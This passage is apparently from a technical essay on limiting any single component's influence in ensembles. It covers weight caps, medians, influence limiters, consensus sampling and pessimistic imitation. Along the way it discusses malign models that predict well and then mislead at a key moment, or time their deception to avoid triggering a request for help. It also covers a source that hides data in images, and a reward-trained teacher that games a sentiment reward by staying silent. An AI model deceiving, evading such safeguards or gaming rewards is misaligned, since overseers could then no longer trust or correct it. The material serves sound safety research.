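The only solution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so two forecasts are enough to determine the weights of a linear pool. More forecasts would make it possible to test whether the ensemble really is a linear pool with fixed weights. If weights estimated from settled questions don't reproduce its answers to unsettled ones, the aggregator is treating the two kinds of question differently. Near-copies are again a problem, because if two components always give the same answer, the equations determine only their combined weight.

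An auditor who sees only the ensemble's combined answers can compare them with the answers of outside models that might resemble its components. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure includes an observed agreement, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. If both models give "yes" a probability of 0.9, their agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.18. If an ensemble agrees about equally with five outside models on settled questions but much more with one of them on unsettled questions, a component related to that model may be dominant on the unsettled questions. The similarity could also come from shared training data.

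An auditor who sees only the ensemble's combined answers can't remove a component, but the developer may remove one when updating the ensemble. If the auditor has kept the ensemble's answers to a fixed list of unsettled questions, they can ask the same questions after each update and see which answers changed. If those answers change a lot while answers to settled questions stay the same, the auditor has good reason to ask the developer what they replaced.

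## How to limit a component's influence, and what the limits cost

A designer can limit a dominant component by capping its weight, using a combining rule that ignores extreme answers, or basing its influence on its past accuracy. The ensemble can also refer the question to a person when its components disagree, or report a range instead of one number. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some stop working when no evidence arrives.

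### Caps on weight

If the designer of a linear pool caps every weight at 0.25, no component can confine the belief to an interval narrower than 0.75 or move it by more than 0.25, even on an unsettled question. Under this cap, the weather service's senior forecaster has a weight of 0.25 and her colleagues have 0.1875 each. Her answer of 0.9 then produces a belief of 0.41 instead of 0.77.

A cap discards some of a good component's information, though sometimes very little. In the earlier voting example, the expert, who was 95% accurate, always overruled her three colleagues, who were each 70% accurate. If a cap keeps her weight just below half, she needs at least one colleague to agree with her, and the group is right 94.2% of the time instead of 95%. If her accuracy drops to 60% on unsettled questions, the same cap raises the group's accuracy on them from 60% to 72%. The designer can measure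 only the loss, so the case for a cap depends on a guess about how far her accuracy drops.

Whoever controls a component can get around a cap on its influence by entering the component several times. In the network Allora, participants called reputers put up a stake and jointly set a consensus. If we ignore an adjustment factor in its formula, each stake counts only up to the average stake. Suppose the senior forecaster stakes $800 and her four colleagues stake $50 each. The average is $200, so the cap reduces her share of the consensus from 80% to 50%. But if she splits her money among 16 accounts of $50, every stake equals the average and her share returns to 80%.

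*Solidago* (2022) describes a scoring system in which voting rights depend on trust. Users get trust partly from an initial allocation and partly from other users who vouch for them. This makes extra accounts less useful, but it gives influence to whoever makes the initial allocation. Language models in an ensemble may duplicate one another by accident, so the designer has to find groups of models that make the same mistakes and cap each group's total weight.

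### Medians and trimmed averages

A component with less than half the weight can't move the weighted median outside the range of the others' answers. If its answer is the highest, the sum of the weights, added in order from the lowest answer, passes one half before reaching that component, because the others hold more than half the weight. The same argument applies in reverse if its answer is the lowest.

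A trimmed average discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. If it discards k answers from each end, k components acting together can't move the average outside the range of the other components' answers.

The table shows how far the senior forecaster can move the belief about the ancient afternoon when her colleagues say 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The trimmed average discards the highest and lowest answers.

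| Rule | She says 0 | She says 0.9 | She says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, her weight 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Linear pool, her weight capped at 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Weighted median, her weight 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Median or trimmed average, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A median gives little protection against a component in the middle when the other components' answers are far apart, as they may be on an unsettled question. Suppose components with 40% of the weight give 0.1, others with 40% give 0.9, and a single component has the remaining 20%. That component can set the median to any value from 0.1 to 0.9, but it could move a linear pool by at most 0.2. Robust averages also ignore extreme answers that are based on better evidence.

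With more than two possible answers, the medians may not add up to 1. If each of three models gives a probability of 0.8 to a different answer and 0.1 to each of the other two, every median is 0.1 and the total is 0.3. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) treat this kind of disagreement as a reason not to answer, to guard against outputs whose harm no inspection can reveal, such as an ordinary-looking image that contains a secret message.

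One algorithm draws an output from an equal mixture of k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models gave it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it abstains. For any set of harmful outputs, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models or outputs are safe.

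Suppose three models give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.3, and s is 2. The two lowest probabilities average 0.25 for "yes" and 0.355 for "no". With R = 3, the algorithm outputs "yes" 39% of the time, outputs "no" 55% and abstains 6%. The equal mixture would output "yes" 50% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. A plain mixture would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of them with R = 1 and in none with R = 4. This was an easy case, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and the third gave its own images a probability of 1.

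Language models may give such different probabilities to any long text that the algorithm almost always abstains, though this is less of a problem for yes-or-no questions. The method also discards good answers that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept this because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) goes further and excludes models from the group decision if the record of failed samples marks them as unsafe for the task.

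### Influence that a component has to earn

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a limit that loosens as a component proves useful. They designed it for recommender systems, where a seller may create many fake accounts to push a product. The designer chooses a number of fake accounts n and a total amount of damage c that the system can tolerate (Resnick and Sami, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, 2008).

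Each rater starts with an allowance of c/n. When a rater tries to change a prediction, the system moves it only far enough that the error can't rise by more than the rater's allowance. Once the user rates the item, the system adds any reduction in error to the allowance or subtracts any increase. No single move can cost more than the allowance, so the allowance never falls below zero:

c/n + (error the rater removed) − (error the rater added) ≥ 0.

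A rater's net damage is therefore at most c/n, and n fake accounts together can do at most c.

Suppose c is 1, n is 100, and the system measures squared error, which is at most 1. Moving a prediction 1% of the way to a new value raises this error by at most 0.01, so a new forecaster can move the prediction 1% of the way to hers. If the prediction is 0.5 and she says 0.9, it becomes 0.504. If it rains, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.246 and her allowance rises to 0.014. After 15 correct forecasts like this one, her allowance exceeds 1 and the system adopts her forecast completely. If the system guarded against 10,000 fake accounts, she would need 29 correct forecasts.

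Limiting influence makes the system ignore some information from honest newcomers while they build up an allowance. Resnick and Sami prove that the amount ignored grows only with the logarithm of n/c. They also prove that any system with the same guarantee must ignore about this much in the worst case, because it can't distinguish a well-informed newcomer from a random guesser until it has seen many ratings. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

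Influencing an unsettled question never changes a forecaster's allowance. A forecaster who has earned an allowance of 1 on weather questions can set the belief about the ancient afternoon to 0.9 without using any of it, and can do the same for every other question that nobody can settle. The theorem still holds, because its measure of damage includes only questions whose answers somebody learns.

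A designer could close this gap by deducting the largest possible damage from the component's allowance at each move and restoring it only when the question is settled. Moving the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 could raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81, so the deduction would be 0.56. An allowance of 1 would then cover one such move but not two. An honest forecaster would face the same deductions, so the ensemble would also lose the benefit of good judgment on these questions.

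*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* addresses a related problem, in which users must decide whether to interact with each other. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. The guarantee covers every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes, so the system doesn't need a single standard of good judgment.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

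Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would. Its components are models of the demonstrator, each of which gives probabilities for the demonstrator's next action. The program updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it does the following:

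1. It ranks the models by posterior weight.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the running total, meaning the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose the program must answer "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it rained on the ancient afternoon. Model A has a weight of 0.9 and gives the demonstrator a 0.99 chance of saying "yes". Model B has a weight of 0.1 and gives the demonstrator a 0.2 chance of saying "yes". If α is 0.05, the program keeps both models. It says "yes" with probability 0.2, says "no" with probability 0.01, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.79. An ordinary mixture would say "yes" with probability 0.911.

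Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, which must be among the components. Cohen and colleagues prove five main results:

- The true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The program asks less and less often, and the probability of asking tends to zero.
- As long as the true model stays among the kept models, the program's action probabilities approach the demonstrator's.
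- Under the same condition, the average difference per step between the course of events with the program in charge and with the demonstrator in charge tends to zero.
- If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it's also unlikely that the event happens under the program while the true model is still among those kept.

The last two results also require that the surroundings respond in the same way whoever chose the action.

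The first result follows from a property of Bayesian updating. If the true model generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior weight never rises. This quantity starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. It exceeds 1/α exactly when the true model's weight falls below α, and the model can drop out only if that happens. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the chance that the true model drops out is at most 1%.

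The guarantee about asking is much weaker in practice. The theorem says that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

With two actions and the same w and α, the bound is about 5 × 10^19 queries. A program that took a billion steps a second could make a query at every step for 1,500 years without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues suspect that better bounds may exist.

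The paper's toy example did far better than the bound. The demonstrator is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by deciding on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She says "yes" to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible models. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other pattern more than 100 times better than the client's own.

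With α = 10^−14, the program asked an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in about three eighths of the steps, so the program asked about 4% of the time when there was a choice to make. After 1,000 steps of one run, the kept models still gave one combination of features for the second client probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the program used 0.11.

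### When one model is too heavy for the threshold

If α is 0.2 instead of 0.05 in the example about ancient rain, the program drops model B, because B has only 0.1 of the total weight. It then uses only model A, so it says "yes" with probability 0.99 and never asks, even if B is the true model. If A and B have predicted all the demonstrator's earlier actions equally well, that evidence does not raise B's weight relative to A's, so B stays excluded.

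The safeguard therefore works only if α is below the true model's weight, and preferably far below it. Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight. They say the main weaknesses of their results are this lack of guidance and the assumption that the true model is among the components.

Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced this work, disagreed about how small α would have to be. They were worried about the kind of component described in the malign prior argument, which predicts well until an important moment and then misleads. If such a component were 100 bits shorter than the true model, it would have about 10^30 times the weight, so α would have to be below 10^−30.

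Lowering α also makes the program ask more often. One participant imagined N models, one of them true, with each of the others differing from it on a separate occasion. The program has to ask on every such occasion, and each answer eliminates only one model, so the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. The total loss of an ordinary Bayesian mixture, by contrast, grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

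Another participant proposed a rule for yes-or-no actions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. Suppose the bad models have a combined prior weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ. The program acts only if the models that favour one action outweigh the rest by more than ε, or if no remaining model disagrees, so bad models alone can't change the choice. The program asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 10,000 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001. One participant thought it quite possible that ε/δ would be 2^100, which would make the rule unusable.

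The post's side of the discussion was more optimistic, because bad models might all choose the same few important moments to mislead, and one question would then eliminate many of them. The other side replied that a capable model would avoid any moment at which other models were likely to trigger a question. The participants did not settle this.

### Using the idea for language models

Developers often train a language model to earn a reward while penalising it for departing from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new model's actions give, on average, that they did not come from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this penalty is unreliable if the base model is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about the humans it imitates.

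The proof relies on the mixture containing, for every hypothesis about the humans, a variant that is identical until some simple event first happens and maximises the reward from then on. A variant that is 20 bits longer has about a millionth of the original's weight, and this ratio stays the same however much human data arrives before the event. A new model that follows the variants after the event therefore has a divergence from the base model of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, over its whole lifetime. A cap on weight would not prevent this, because the variant already has very little weight and the training process favours it.

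Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model from 2023. They trained a copy to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies, and limited its divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to output nothing, and the student then output nothing in return. With the 10-nat limit, the teacher had moderate success with the same strategy.

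A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the original produces about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers are this silent even that often. A language model that judged pairs of transcripts preferred the original to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that reward training can amplify simple behaviour that a base model hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test whether the best ways to earn reward are simple.

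The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. If the true model is among those kept, this probability is never higher than the demonstrator's, so any model that stays within a given divergence limit from the pessimistic imitator also stays within that limit from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator would take an action with probability 0.001, but a wrong model with a tenth of the weight gives it 0.2. The mixture then gives the action a probability of 0.021, so a model that always takes it at that step diverges from the mixture by 3.9 nats. The same model diverges from the pessimistic imitator by at least 6.9 nats.

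There may be no way to act within the limit, so the model must be free to refuse and ask for help. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They think an ensemble of models might help, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

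*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies caution to the reward instead of the actions. Removing the KL penalty let the language model exploit errors in an ordinary reward model, but improved its performance with a pessimistic one. The paper measured performance by how often the language model's responses beat human ones, so the result is weak evidence about responses whose quality nobody can judge.

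Other researchers have removed the Bayesian mixture. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that an agent can avoid catastrophe with high probability without Bayesian inference. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to an agent that must also earn reward. The agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is too far, by some distance measure, from any it has seen. Its average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both tend to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

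This kind of agent has no model weights for one component to dominate, but its distance measure determines which situations count as familiar. A question about ancient rain might look familiar enough that the agent doesn't ask. Learning is also slow when situations differ in many ways. With ten dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^(21/22), so taking a million times as many steps only roughly halves the bound on the average shortfall.

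### Reporting a range

A designer who can't justify one prior can use several, update each by Bayes' rule, and report the lowest and highest resulting beliefs. Suppose component A gives ancient rain a probability of 0.99, the rest give it 0.2, and the designer allows A any prior weight from 0.1 to 0.9. The ensemble's belief in ancient rain then ranges from 0.28 to 0.91. If A forecasts the weather as well as the rest, this range never changes. If A gives each day's actual weather only 99% of the probability that the rest give it, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.24 after 500 days.

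The range still depends on which priors the designer includes. Including every weight strictly between 0 and 1, which might seem the most neutral choice, would prevent the ensemble from learning. However badly A forecast, some prior in the set would give A a starting weight close enough to 1 to keep it dominant, so the range would still run from 0.2 to 0.99 after any finite number of observations. A useful range therefore requires limits on the priors, and evidence about the ancient afternoon can't supply them.

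A range also makes decisions harder. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rained on the ancient afternoon and trades at 50 cents. It's worth 28 cents under one prior and 91 cents under another. If the designer acts only when a trade has an expected profit under every prior, the ensemble will neither buy nor sell, and a single unfavourable prior is enough to prevent either action. If the designer uses the midpoint of the range, the result is again a single number, determined by the most extreme priors.

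### When no single number is neutral

If components disagree about an unsettled question, any single number for their combined belief depends on a choice of weights or comes from outside the ensemble. A default of 0.5, for example, replaces the components' answers with the designer's.

The designer can make that choice openly by publishing the weights, the reasons for them and each component's answer. Anyone who thinks A deserves a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.9 can then work out that the belief should be 0.595 instead of 0.911. This lets people see and dispute A's influence but doesn't reduce it. Reporting a range shows the disagreement more directly but gives less guidance about what to do.

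The ensemble can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues count abstention as safe, which is reasonable for an image that somebody can do without, but it may be unsafe when a decision can't wait. A participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* worried that all well-behaved systems might stop to wait for help at the same time. Abstention also lets anyone who can create disagreement block answers. With s = 1 in consensus sampling, a single hostile model can prevent the ensemble from ever answering.

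Asking a person for answers gives that person the privileged role. Suppose the imitator with models A and B asks the demonstrator about the ancient afternoon, and the demonstrator says "no". A's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.10, although nobody has learned anything about that afternoon's weather. The demonstrator decides which models gain weight without having any weight in the mixture, much as token holders decide which traders a prediction market pays. Asking several people would spread this influence, but the designer would then need a rule for combining their answers.
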